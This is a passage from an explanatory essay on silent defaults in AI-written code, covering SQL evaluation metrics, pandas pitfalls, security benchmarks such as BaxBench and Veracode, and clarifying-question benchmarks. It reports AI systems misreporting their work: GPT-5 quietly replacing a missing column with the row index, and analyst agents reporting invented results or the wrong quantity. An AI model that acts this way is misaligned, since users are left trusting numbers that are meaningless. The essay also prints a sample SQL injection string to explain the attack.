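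To validate ROSE, the researchers had pairs of experts judge generated queries and kept the 585 on which both experts agreed. They measured each metric's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, ROSE scored 80.43%, compared with 25.56% for execution accuracy. On the queries from BIRD alone, the figures were 80.68% and 43.56%.

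ROSE raises the scores of strong models considerably. On 500 questions from BIRD, GPT-5 scored 55.74% by execution accuracy and 88.93% by ROSE. SpotIt lowers scores on the same benchmark because it rejects any difference from the reference that it can find, while ROSE accepts any reading it rates as reasonable. A high ROSE score therefore shows that a model usually chose a defensible reading, but not that the user wanted that reading.

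Pei and colleagues also wrote rules for unstated details into the judge's instructions. If the question does not mention ties, ROSE accepts either a query that returns every top item or one that returns a single item. It allows duplicates and missing values in a list, but not where they distort a count or a maximum.

Other people might choose different rules. Under the instructions, "how many customers" means distinct customers, so a query that counts the same customer twice is wrong, but Klopfenstein and colleagues treated a very similar question about patients as ambiguous. Under another rule, "after" a year includes that year, while "before" a year excludes it. If a user asks for sales after 2012 and does not want sales from 2012, a query that ROSE marks as correct would give the wrong total.

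ROSE and the experts also sometimes disagreed about duplicates. One BIRD question asks how many accounts have running contracts at a branch. The generated query counted loans, which gave the right number only because no account in the database had two. The experts accepted the query and ROSE rejected it. Queries like this, correct on the current data but likely to fail on other data, made up 15 of ROSE's 29 disagreements with the experts on BIRD.

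ROSE is probably less reliable on silent defaults than on the validation set, which includes only queries on which two experts agreed. This filter removes many of the questions that reasonable people read differently, a bias that Pei and colleagues acknowledge.

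## Data analysis that runs and returns a wrong number

People who analyse data in Python usually load it into a table with pandas, a widely used library, then clean, group and combine the rows before calculating anything. A model that writes this code makes choices at every step.

### A column that does not exist

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, described a small test of this in the *IEEE Spectrum* article *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (2026). He started from two lines of code that load a file and add 1 to a column:

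```python
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
```

The file has no column called `index_value`, so Python stops with an error that names the column. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, asked for a fix, and told the models to return only finished code, without commentary. No code can recover data that isn't in the file, so the most helpful answer is to point out that the column is missing.

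Twiss ran ten trials per model. Three times, GPT-4 ignored the instruction and explained the problem. Six times it wrote code that would report the missing column, and once it repeated the original code. In nine trials, GPT-4.1 printed a list of the table's columns and added a comment suggesting that the user check it. GPT-5 used the row index in place of the missing column all ten times. Twiss describes a similar but less consistent trend in Anthropic's Claude models.

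The row index is the number that pandas gives each row when it loads a file, starting from 0. Suppose `index_value` should have held a monthly price index.

| Row index | Month | Price index | Intended result | Result from the row index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January | 104 | 105 | 1 |
| 1 | February | 107 | 108 | 2 |
| 2 | March | 111 | 112 | 3 |

The code runs, but the whole numbers it puts in the new column only record the order of the rows. If the file listed March first, March would get 1. The average of the new column is (*n* + 1)/2 for any file with *n* rows, whatever the prices were.

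Ten trials per model is a small sample, but a difference of ten to none between GPT-5 and GPT-4 is too large to attribute to chance. By the calculation used earlier for matching programs, GPT-5 could still behave differently up to 26% of the time. Testing only one task is a more serious limitation. The name `index_value` resembles "index", so GPT-5 may have made a reasonable guess at what somebody meant to type. The same replacement for a column called `blood_pressure` would be absurd, but Twiss did not test other names.

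The instruction to return only code also affects the comparison. GPT-4's three explanations broke that instruction, so a newer model could look worse simply because it follows instructions more closely. A model could still give a warning in a code comment, as GPT-4.1 did.

Twiss suggests that newer models have learned from whether users accept their code, which rewards code that runs. His test cannot rule out that the models were instead following instructions more closely or responding to the suggestive column name. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the counts may not apply to current models.

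### Missing labels and joins in pandas

Twiss's user at least saw an error message before asking for help. Many choices in pandas produce none. Take a table of waiting times at two clinics, in which one patient's clinic is missing:

| clinic | days |
|---|---|
| North | 10 |
| North | 20 |
| South | 30 |
| (missing) | 100 |

The usual way to calculate the average wait for each clinic is:

```python
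df.groupby("clinic")["days"].mean()
```

This returns 15 days for North and 30 for South. The fourth patient is missing because `groupby` leaves out rows without a group label unless the programmer adds `dropna=False`. With that setting, the result has a third group with an average of 100. If the patient went to South, the correct average for South is 65. A SQL query with `GROUP BY` would have put the unlabeled row in its own group.

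A pandas filter can keep rows with missing values that the same condition in SQL would drop. *A Systematic Review of Common Beginner Programming Mistakes in Data Engineering* (2025) describes students who had to select children with at least one dose of chickenpox vaccine. One solution used the condition `!= 0`, which in pandas also selects children whose number of doses is missing. For four children with 0, 1, 2 and an unknown number of doses, `!= 0` selects three, while `> 0` selects the correct two. In SQL both conditions select two, so a condition that works in a query can give a different count when moved to pandas.

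When a column has missing data, its minimum can depend on which function the code calls. *RuleFlow* (2026) examines model-written rules for making pandas code faster, some of which change the result when data are missing. One faulty rule involves the minimum function in NumPy, the numerical library pandas is built on. For a column containing 4, 7 and a missing value, pandas returns 4, while NumPy's ordinary minimum of the underlying values returns `nan` ("not a number", a marker for missing data). Python's built-in `min` returns `nan` if the missing value comes first and 4 otherwise.

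Joins can repeat rows in pandas as they can in SQL. Unlike a normal SQL join, the pandas function `merge` also matches rows when the key, such as a customer number, is missing in both tables. If three payments and four customer records all lack a customer number, `merge` produces 12 rows from them, and each payment is counted four times in the total.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a larger case. The task was to average an index of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, using three files with 8,760 hourly measurements each. The files had no header, so `read_csv` took the first row of measurements as the column names. The merge that followed produced a table 260 times too large but raised no error. The paper's tool caught the problem with a simple check for sudden jumps in the number of rows.

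*Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) describes a join in R, another data analysis language, that left every value missing in the column from the second table. R gave no warning, and a row count would not catch the error because the result still had three rows. Summing such a column in pandas would return 0, whereas SQL's `SUM` returns NULL. The paper proposes that programmers declare what the joined table should look like, including its size and where values may be missing, so that the code stops if the result differs.

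### One regression, 480 attempts

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same task many times to see how much such choices matter in a complete analysis. The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024. Each program had to combine 12 yearly files, mark reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fit a regression line relating that rate to the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

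The researchers used four temperature settings and either one prompt for the whole task or five prompts in sequence. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. Like Twiss, they told the models to return only code.

The output files almost always had the right columns and data types. Exact matches with the researchers' own analysis were least common in the two steps that prepare the data for the regression, marking reappointments and calculating rates. The slopes of the fitted lines varied in size and sign, and they formed clusters, which suggests that the programs processed the data in a few distinct ways. Results differed between runs even at temperature zero.

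Most programs, like the human analysis, found no statistically significant relationship, but a few of those written from a single prompt could have led a user to report one. Differences from the human results would matter more in a study where the evidence was close to the usual significance threshold.

Cui and Alexander trace part of the variation to missing organisation names, which affect 1.5% of the records, or about 56. The regression gives equal weight to every combination of organisation and year, however few records it contains. With about 17 organisations a year, there are roughly 200 combinations, and keeping the missing names as a group could add up to 12 more. A default that affects 1.5% of the records can therefore add or remove about 6% of the regression's data points. The researchers worked in R, where the most common grouping function keeps missing labels, while the models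 wrote Python. Some of the disagreement may come just from this difference between the languages.

The instruction for marking reappointments is also incomplete. The program must set the reappointment column to "true" when the same person, position and organisation have appeared before. But the original data already mark 874 records as reappointments, and the instruction doesn't specify whether to keep those marks. A program that overwrites the column would lose the mark on anyone whose first appointment was before 2013. That would lower the reappointment rates, which could explain why the models' rates were nearly always lower than the human ones when they differed. Cui and Alexander did not test this explanation.

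The researchers also acknowledge that their analysis is only one of several valid ones, so a different result is not necessarily wrong. The study covers one dataset, and the models could not look at the data or revise their code.

### AI analysts with the same data

An agent that can inspect the data might notice missing labels and odd totals, but it still has to choose a method. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents run 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets, using two Claude models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit.

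One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 teams of human researchers tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The AI analysts also disagreed. On a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and whether to combine survey years.

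Some runs reported invented results or the wrong quantity. A separate agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them. The remaining 3,303 analyses still differed in the size and direction of the effects they found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the analysts, so the audit may have favoured that model's habits.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible and one that openly encouraged a search for supporting results. These differences are not silent defaults, since the user asked for a slant. The difference was modest between prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, which is the more relevant comparison.

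*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of belief. In studies from political science, public health, psychology and biology, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which human researchers' beliefs had little association with their results, while the other paper describes researchers whose findings on immigration tended to match their politics. How strongly a prompt expresses the belief could explain part of the difference between the AI results.

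A single choice can account for most of the disagreement between analyses of the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses on the same New York Stock Exchange trading data. For each hypothesis, the researchers identified the choice that best explained the spread in estimates, and in the clearest case it accounted for 95% of the variance. For four of the six, the range covering the middle half of the estimates was more than three times the median agent's standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a single analysis. A user who saw only one of these reports would get an error margin that left out most of the uncertainty.

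The choice also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 of the 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. All 50 based on Claude Opus used variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over long and short periods. Somebody who ran Opus 50 times would see no hint of an alternative measure, much as in semantic collapse. The agents never proposed some of the choices that human researchers did.

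A checklist of known choices would only partly help. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the study's fixed list of analytical choices, and that one such decision changed a conclusion. But a detailed specification can narrow the range of results. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study, the estimates clustered around that team's result. The details the method left open did not change the conclusion, though the test covered only one method on a well-known dataset.

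### Reports on ambiguous phrases

A specification can only settle the details that its writer notices. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026), a model looks for gaps in the specification before any code is written. For each gap, the model has to quote the ambiguous phrase, explain why the ambiguity matters, ask the user a question and offer two readings, with the recommended one first. Jahan and Wang's lists for small functions instead had the model state what it currently assumed.

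The main test used a request to analyse particle collisions that may have produced a pair of top quarks. The program had to select collisions with certain particles and jets (narrow sprays of particles), then reconstruct the top quark from them. Six open models each examined the request ten times and could submit up to three reports per run. They submitted 172 reports out of a possible 180.

| Model | Useful | Partly useful | Off-target | No report |
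|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 13 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 79 | 55 | 8 |

The request required "exactly one lepton", which here means an electron or a muon. A useful report included the question of whether the limit applied to both kinds together or to each kind separately. A collision with one electron and one muon fails under the first reading and passes under the second.

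The 172 reports show mainly that the models filled the slots they were given. Only 38 of the reports (22%) were useful, and the two largest models wrote 30 of them. The "partly useful" group includes questions about choices that the request had already settled. Of the 42 reports about the order of the selection steps, none was useful and 35 were off-target. ChatGPT first classified the reports and the researchers reviewed its classifications, but they did not record which version of ChatGPT they used.

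In a later test with Qwen3-32B on seven requests, 143 of 208 reports were about points that the request had already settled, and only 47 were about real gaps. Another version of the prompt asked for every possible ambiguity instead of at most three. It produced about eight candidates per run, including some gaps that the shorter lists missed. For the top-quark request, six of ten long lists included a question about which jets to count in a sum of their momentum, and none of the 30 short reports did, but a user would have to read many more questions to find it.

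The same request also produced a silent default that removed about a third of the collisions from the analysis. The request included a chart of the top quark's reconstructed mass with an axis from 100 to 250 GeV, the unit physicists use for such masses. In nine of ten runs, Qwen3-14B wrote a program that also discarded every collision outside that range, which left 1,205. The tenth program did not apply the cut and kept 1,777.

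Choosing the most common result from ten runs would have selected the smaller number. The one program without the extra cut also had a coding error that left its chart empty, so it looked broken. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, applied the cut in all ten runs.

Hammad and Nojiri also built two checks for finished code. One describes what the program does for each item in the request, and the other compares that description with the request. Neither identified the extra cut in any of the nine affected runs. The researchers' list of six gaps in the request, which they used to judge the models' questions, also omits the cut.

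They then rewrote the request to explicitly tell the program to discard collisions outside 100 to 250 GeV, and the mismatch disappeared in ten new runs with Qwen3-32B. The models had already been making this cut by default, so the new wording solves the problem only for a physicist who wanted the cut.

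## Security requirements that nobody stated

A wrong default in security may change nothing the user ever sees, unlike one in a data analysis, which changes a number the user receives. Someone who asks for a login page will probably try it with a correct password and a wrong one, and both attempts can go as expected on a page that is easy to break into. The request seldom specifies how to store passwords, how many wrong guesses to allow, or what to do with text that a visitor wrote to cause harm, but the code has to handle each of these in some way.

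### One query, written in two ways

Suppose a program looks up contacts in a database and keeps the name that a visitor typed in a variable called `name`. There are two common ways to run the query in Python:

```python
# Joined strings
db.execute("SELECT * FROM contacts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Bound parameter
db.execute("SELECT * FROM contacts WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The first version pastes the name into the query, so the database receives a single string with nothing to mark which part the visitor typed. The second puts a question mark in the query where the name would go and passes the name separately, so the database treats the name only as a value to compare, whatever characters it contains.

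| Visitor types | Joined strings | Bound parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | Anna Berg | Anna Berg |
| Anna Borg (not in the list) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sean O'Brien | An error | Sean O'Brien |
| `x' OR '1'='1` | Every contact | Nothing |

The two versions give the same results for the first two names. In the third row, the apostrophe ends the quoted name early, and the rest is not valid SQL. In the last row, the apostrophes turn the visitor's text into an extra condition that is true for every contact, so the first version returns the whole address book. Programmers call this attack *SQL injection*. The error for Sean O'Brien is a warning, but a user who never tries a name with an apostrophe won't see it.

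Unlike letter case, this detail has a clear right answer, since hardly any user would choose the first version if asked. Other security details have less obvious answers. Locking an account after five wrong passwords stops a thief from guessing, but it also lets a stranger lock out the owner.

The earlier estimate of how many searches it takes to notice a missing contact assumed that people type names without trying to break anything. That assumption doesn't hold for an attacker, who looks for an input on which the two versions behave differently and may try it first.

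A default of this kind can spread through a program. In *You still have to study*, Götz and Schaad (2024) asked four coding assistants to build a small application for personal notes. GitHub Copilot wrote a function, `query_database(query)`, that takes the complete query as one string and has no place for bound parameters. Any code that uses this function to look up a visitor's input has to paste the input into the query first.

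### BaxBench

BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, measures security separately from whether a program works. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and extends it; four of the five researchers also helped create BaxBench. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, such as a login service, a forum and a file search. Each specifies the server side of a web application, including the requests it accepts and the responses it should return. Models implement each scenario in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks.

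The benchmark starts each program in an isolated environment, runs functional tests, and then attacks it. A program counts as correct if it passes the functional tests, and as correct and secure if every attack also fails. A successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but the attacks can miss flaws, so the security score is an upper limit.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) quotes the benchmark's published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 under three prompts. The first does not mention security. The second adds a general reminder to follow security best practices. The third names the weaknesses the attacks will test for, which a real user could rarely do. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

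| Prompt | Program fails functional tests | Works, but an attack succeeds | Works, and every attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 54 (14%) | 118 (30%) | 220 (56%) |
| General reminder | 60 (15%) | 73 (19%) | 259 (66%) |
| Names the weaknesses | 75 (19%) | 48 (12%) | 269 (69%) |

Without a reminder, about a third of the working programs (118 of 338) are open to attack. The general reminder, a single vague sentence, adds 39 secure programs, and the detailed one adds 49. The same model wrote all of these programs, so it could produce a secure version in dozens of cases where it had not done so by default. Farinha calls these specification failures, as opposed to capability failures, in which the model cannot write the secure version.

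Von Arx and colleagues found a similar effect with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A general reminder raised the share of its programs that were both correct and secure from 60% to 70%. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because they leave out attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processing time. The researchers excluded these attacks because many relied on limits the task never specified, such as how much data a program should accept. Security tests, like reference tests, can therefore assume one particular interpretation of the task.

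### Stricter attacks and new tasks

The scores also depend on how thorough the attacks are. Von Arx and colleagues built AutoBaxBuilder, which uses GPT-5 to write new scenarios, tests and attacks, and checks each attack on a vulnerable program and a repaired one. When the researchers used its attacks on the original 28 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 60% to 44%. They inspected all 71 new attacks and found only one unsound, so most of the drop probably reflects real flaws that the original attacks missed.

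Passing functional tests appears to be a poor guide to security. On 40 new scenarios, 83% of the model's programs worked, but only 36% were also secure. On the ten hardest scenarios, which have about five types of request each, 83% still worked, but only 25% were also secure.

SQL injection, the textbook example, has become rare. The new attacks exposed it in 1% of working programs across the original scenarios, compared with 14% for cross-site scripting and 48% for poor checking of input. Cross-site scripting means putting one visitor's text into a web page in a way that makes other visitors' browsers run it as code. The SQL injection figure is low partly because few scenarios test for it, but in most of those that do, more than 95% of working programs resisted the attack. Bound parameters may have become so common in training code that models now usually write them, while no equally standard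 practice covers every kind of input check.

Coding agents do not remove the problem either. Von Arx and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside Claude Code, where it could run its program, and told it to write its own tests for correctness and security. On the original benchmark, 54% of its programs were correct and secure, compared with 70% when it answered once, with the general reminder. GPT-5 improved from 52% to 59% with an agent, mainly because more of its programs worked. The instructions differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent.

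The security company Endor Labs reports a wider gap on its benchmark of real-world tasks, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In spring 2026, the best results were 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code. Claude Fable 5.1 has since beaten both, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

### What happens when the prompt asks for security

Asking for secure code works best when the person asking knows what to request. Götz and Schaad began with prompts that did not mention security, then asked for "secure" code, then added hints, and finally gave full instructions. Up to 65% of the code was insecure at first, depending on the assistant. With enough guidance, almost all the assistants produced close to 100% secure code. One trained engineer judged the code and guided the assistants, so the final figure depends on the engineer as well as the models.

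Farinha tested whether a tool could supply this knowledge. The tool selects security requirements for each task from a manual and passes them to the model. It has no information about which attacks will follow. On 59 short Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both rose from 12 to 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

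The result on BaxBench's 28 scenarios was similar. With the requirements, attacks succeeded against three working programs instead of nine, but only 21 programs worked, compared with 26 without them. So the number of correct and secure programs barely changed, from 17 to 18.

Some of the lost programs failed because of unstated details in the functional tests. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the task set no minimum and the test registered a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Farinha then replaced such values with ones that follow published standards. In one of two series of runs with an agent, the requirements then produced 20 correct and secure programs and the plain prompt produced 17. In the other series, both produced 19. He chose these replacements after seeing the first results.

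Stricter code has silent defaults too. Asked to calculate Fibonacci numbers, the model with the security requirements added a limit of 100,000 on the position in the sequence. This prevents a visitor from tying up the computer with an enormous request, but someone who wants the 200,000th number gets an error. In the BaxBench programs, the requirements led the model to switch off the application's built-in documentation in 21 of 28 cases, which it never did with the plain prompt. A developer who relies on that documentation could be puzzled to find it missing.

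Farinha wrote the manual and built the tool, so he has an interest in the outcome. He also generated only one program per task in each condition and classified the failures himself. His results are better evidence that security requirements change a model's defaults than that the requirements produce more usable programs.

### Veracode's tests

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing insecure code, runs a larger series of tests on models that receive no security instructions. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* covers 11 new models and 80 programming tasks, which span four languages and four types of vulnerability.

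Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of testing. Nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. In the latest round, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 68%, and six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. Python code passed 63% of the time and Java code 30%. Models trained specifically for programming did no better than general ones.

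The average has barely changed since the previous edition. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that models given a choice between a secure and an insecure method chose the insecure one 45% of the time.

Veracode's figures measure less than BaxBench's. Code without syntax errors may still fail to do its job, so the figures do not show how many working programs are insecure. The published summaries also do not report results for prompts that ask for secure code. It is unclear how the averages fit together. The company gives 51% to 53% for every model size but 56% overall, which is possible only if the figures cover different sets of models.

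Models did far worse than average on cross-site scripting, with a pass rate of 15% in Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). Veracode has a commercial reason to stress such failures, but independent tests also found frequent failures. In four BaxBench scenarios that von Arx and colleagues tested for this flaw, between 6% and 56% of working programs resisted the attack.

### Letter case as a security weakness

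Mishandling letter case can also be a security flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists it as *CWE-178*, "Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity". The entry covers programs that do not properly account for differences in case when they identify a resource, such as a file or a user, or check its properties.

A website that ignores case makes passwords weaker. An eight-letter password then has 26 possible characters in each position instead of 52, so an attacker has 1/256 as many passwords to try.

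A case-sensitive filter can also miss text it is meant to catch. MITRE gives the example of a program that tries to prevent cross-site scripting by replacing the word "script" in a visitor's text. It replaces only the lower-case form, but browsers also accept "SCRIPT" and "ScRiPt".

Many of the cases MITRE lists involve two parts of a system with different case rules, often a program and the file system beneath it. The usual rules for file names are:

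| System | Default rule | `Report.txt` and `report.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Ignores case | The same file |
| macOS | Ignores case | The same file |
| Linux | Case-sensitive | Two different files |

These are defaults, and all three systems offer ways to change them. Windows and macOS also keep the capitals the user typed, so a folder listing doesn't reveal that these systems ignore case when matching names.

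Suppose a web server blocks requests for a folder called `private` and compares names exactly. A request for `Private` gets past the check. On Linux, the request fails because no folder has that name, but on Windows it opens the protected folder. A developer who tests the code only on Linux has no reason to suspect a problem.

Exploit Intel's *CWE-178* lists 55 known vulnerabilities of this class. One of them, CVE-2025-59944, affected the AI code editor Cursor, which used a case-sensitive check on file names even on systems that ignore case. Cursor's developers fixed it in version 1.7. None of the sources found attributes the faulty check to an AI.

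Ignoring case everywhere would not solve the problem. OpenFGA, a program that controls what each user may do, is meant to treat "user:Alice" and "user:alice" as different users. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records that versions before 1.18.0 could treat them as the same user when storing data in MySQL. This could happen because MySQL ignores case by default.

Comparing e-mail addresses carries a security risk whether or not the code ignores case. Case never matters in the part after the @ sign. The e-mail standard leaves the part before it to the receiving mail system, and nearly all mail systems ignore case there too. A website that compares addresses exactly may therefore give one person two accounts, under Anna@example.com and anna@example.com, or let someone return after a ban by changing a capital. A website that ignores case avoids this, but it could send one person's password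 reset to another if their mail system distinguishes capitals. For most websites the second risk is tiny, so ignoring case is the better default. Full case folding is riskier because it also merges addresses that differ in spelling, such as those with ß and ss.

MITRE recommends converting names to one standard form before checking them, and accepting only names on an approved list where possible. This works only if the check follows the same rule as the operating system or database that later uses the name, and people who request a program seldom mention which one that will be.

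How often models make this mistake is unknown. The new scenarios by von Arx and colleagues cover 11 types of weakness but not CWE-178, so a program could mishandle letter case and still count as secure.

### Whether people do any better

Human programmers leave out the same requirements. MITRE's entry on letter case dates from 2006, before language models wrote code, and the insecure patterns that models reproduce come from code that people published. BaxBench and Veracode report no scores for human programmers on the same tasks, so their results cannot show whether models are worse than people.

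The closest comparison is a 2023 experiment that Götz and Schaad summarise, in which people solved security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one. According to Farinha's summary, they were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who put more effort into their exchanges with the assistant got better results, which fits the later findings on security reminders.

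That experiment compared people with and without an assistant, and did not test a model working alone. The assistants of the time were also much weaker than current models. The experiment is some evidence that AI help can make security worse, but it cannot show whether a current model omits these requirements more often than a professional would.

The comparison also depends on who would otherwise have written the program. A professional at a company with written security rules is expected to follow them even if the request doesn't repeat them, and colleagues may review the code. A model receives those rules only if somebody puts them in the prompt. A user who cannot program might otherwise have no program at all, and is also the least likely to know that a query should use bound parameters.

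## Whether models and coding agents ask first

A *clarifying question* is one the model asks the user about an unstated detail before it writes code. It lets the user make a choice that would otherwise be a silent default. A user who doesn't know about bound parameters can probably still say whether strangers will use the program. For the question to help, the model has to notice the missing detail, ask about it, and use the answer correctly.

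### Code or one question

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask about the right detail. An earlier benchmark, HumanEvalComm, also gives models flawed requests and checks whether they ask questions, but it doesn't record exactly what is unclear in each task.

The researchers took 419 problems from LiveCodeBench and made them ambiguous only by deleting text. Two doctoral students made the deletions and, for each one, wrote a key question and an answer taken from the deleted words. Of the tasks, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three, an average of 1.65 key questions per task. In one task, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, which give 25 and 7 when A is 2 and B is 3.

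The model was instructed to ask exactly one question if it found the request ambiguous, and otherwise to return finished code. GPT-4o compared each question with the students' list. If a question matched a key question, the model received the answer. Otherwise, the model was told that the point was not ambiguous, even if the question was sensible and the students had not thought of it. The exchange ended when the model returned code or after six rounds.

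| Model | Questions per task | Solved after any questions | Solved with the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

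Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per task, so it went straight to code on at least 71% of the tasks, although every request had a gap and the instructions invited questions. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 asked nothing on at least 30% of the tasks. Claude asked slightly less often when it was allowed to reason before answering.

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than the tasks required, but many were not about the missing details. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on tasks with one gap, asking the key question 30% of the time. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time, and on tasks with three, almost none asked all three.

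Fang and colleagues also score how early the key questions come. If *hᵢ* is 1 when the *i*-th question is a new key question and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of questions asked and *K* the number of key questions, the score is

TKQR is the sum of hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) over all *n* questions, divided by the sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) over the first min(*n*, *K*).

On a task with two key questions, a model that asks something irrelevant and then one of the key questions scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks one key question and then writes code scores 1, although it never asked the other. The measure is therefore lenient towards models that stop early, but the scores were still only 0.07 to 0.30.

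A second score is meant to penalise asking the wrong number of questions, but its target is one more than the number of key questions. A model that asks exactly one question on a task with one gap therefore scores only 0.5 out of 1. The question counts in the table are easier to interpret.

### Which details models asked about

How often models asked depended on the kind of detail that was missing. Three of the five models tested without reasoning asked every key question about numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. The highest rate for questions about comparison rules, such as how to break ties, was 12.5%. The request for a customer's average order value and largest order specifies neither rounding nor how to handle tied orders, so these results suggest a model would be more likely to ask about rounding.

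These percentages probably come from very few questions. A rate of 12.5% could be one question out of eight, and the three models that reached 66.7% on units of measurement may have asked two out of three. The benchmark has no separate category for letter case.

Some of the deleted text was also less important than the benchmark implies. In one published example, the program has to find "one shortest palindrome" that begins with a given text. The students deleted an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA. The model then wrote a program that appends the whole text in reverse, giving ABCCBA. Fang and colleagues blame the missing example, but the request still required the shortest palindrome, and ABCCBA is one letter too long.

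Another example describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. The deleted sentence was a guarantee that the stack would never be empty. The faulty program started with an empty stack, which contradicts the description's first sentence. In both cases a careful reader could have written the right program without asking, so a model that doesn't ask a question in this benchmark is not always making a silent default choice. LiveCodeBench descriptions repeat information, so it is hard to create a real gap by deleting one passage.

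All the models solved fewer tasks than they did with the full description, with drops of 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points. These drops also call for caution, because a small part of them seems to come from spreading the information over a conversation. Even when the researchers supplied every key question and answer in advance, results stayed slightly below those for the full description.

### Models asked whether a request is ambiguous

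Models rarely ask questions, yet *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that they tend to judge requests unclear when asked directly.

The Orchid benchmark has 1,304 Python tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. For each task, DeepSeek-V3 wrote four ambiguous versions: one with a word that has two meanings, one with a sentence that can be parsed in two ways, one with an unclear phrase, and one with a missing detail. People checked and corrected 1,312 of the 5,216 versions, covering 328 tasks.

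One version of HumanEval's task 7, the substring search, replaces "substring" with "pattern" in its instructions. A pattern could be ordinary text or a regular expression, a notation in which `a*` stands for any number of a's. If `a*` is ordinary text, searching for it in "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" finds nothing. If it is a regular expression, the paper lists the first three texts as the result, but Python would also return "b", because "any number" includes zero. The function is still called `filter_by_substring`, which makes the task less ambiguous because the name suggests ordinary text.

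Task 131 originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits. In the version with a missing detail, this becomes "the product of the digits". For 3526, a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180, but the reference tests require 15. Few readers of the new request would think to leave out the even digits, so a model has little reason to ask. Some of Larbi and colleagues' incomplete descriptions have the same problem.

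The ambiguous wording lowered pass@1 by an average of 7.2 percentage points across six models. Much of this drop comes from GPT-4, whose scores on the BigCodeBench tasks fell by 27 to 32 points for every type of ambiguity. No other model lost more than about 10 points on those tasks. GPT-4's uniform drop suggests a problem with the test, perhaps in how the model formatted its answers, though the paper does not examine this. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, the average loss is about 4.4 points.

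In a separate test, Yang, Hu and colleagues showed models both the original and the ambiguous requests, asked whether each was ambiguous, and told them to explain any problem without writing code. About half of the requests the models called ambiguous were originals. A model that called every request ambiguous would be right half the time, because each comparison used equal numbers of both kinds.

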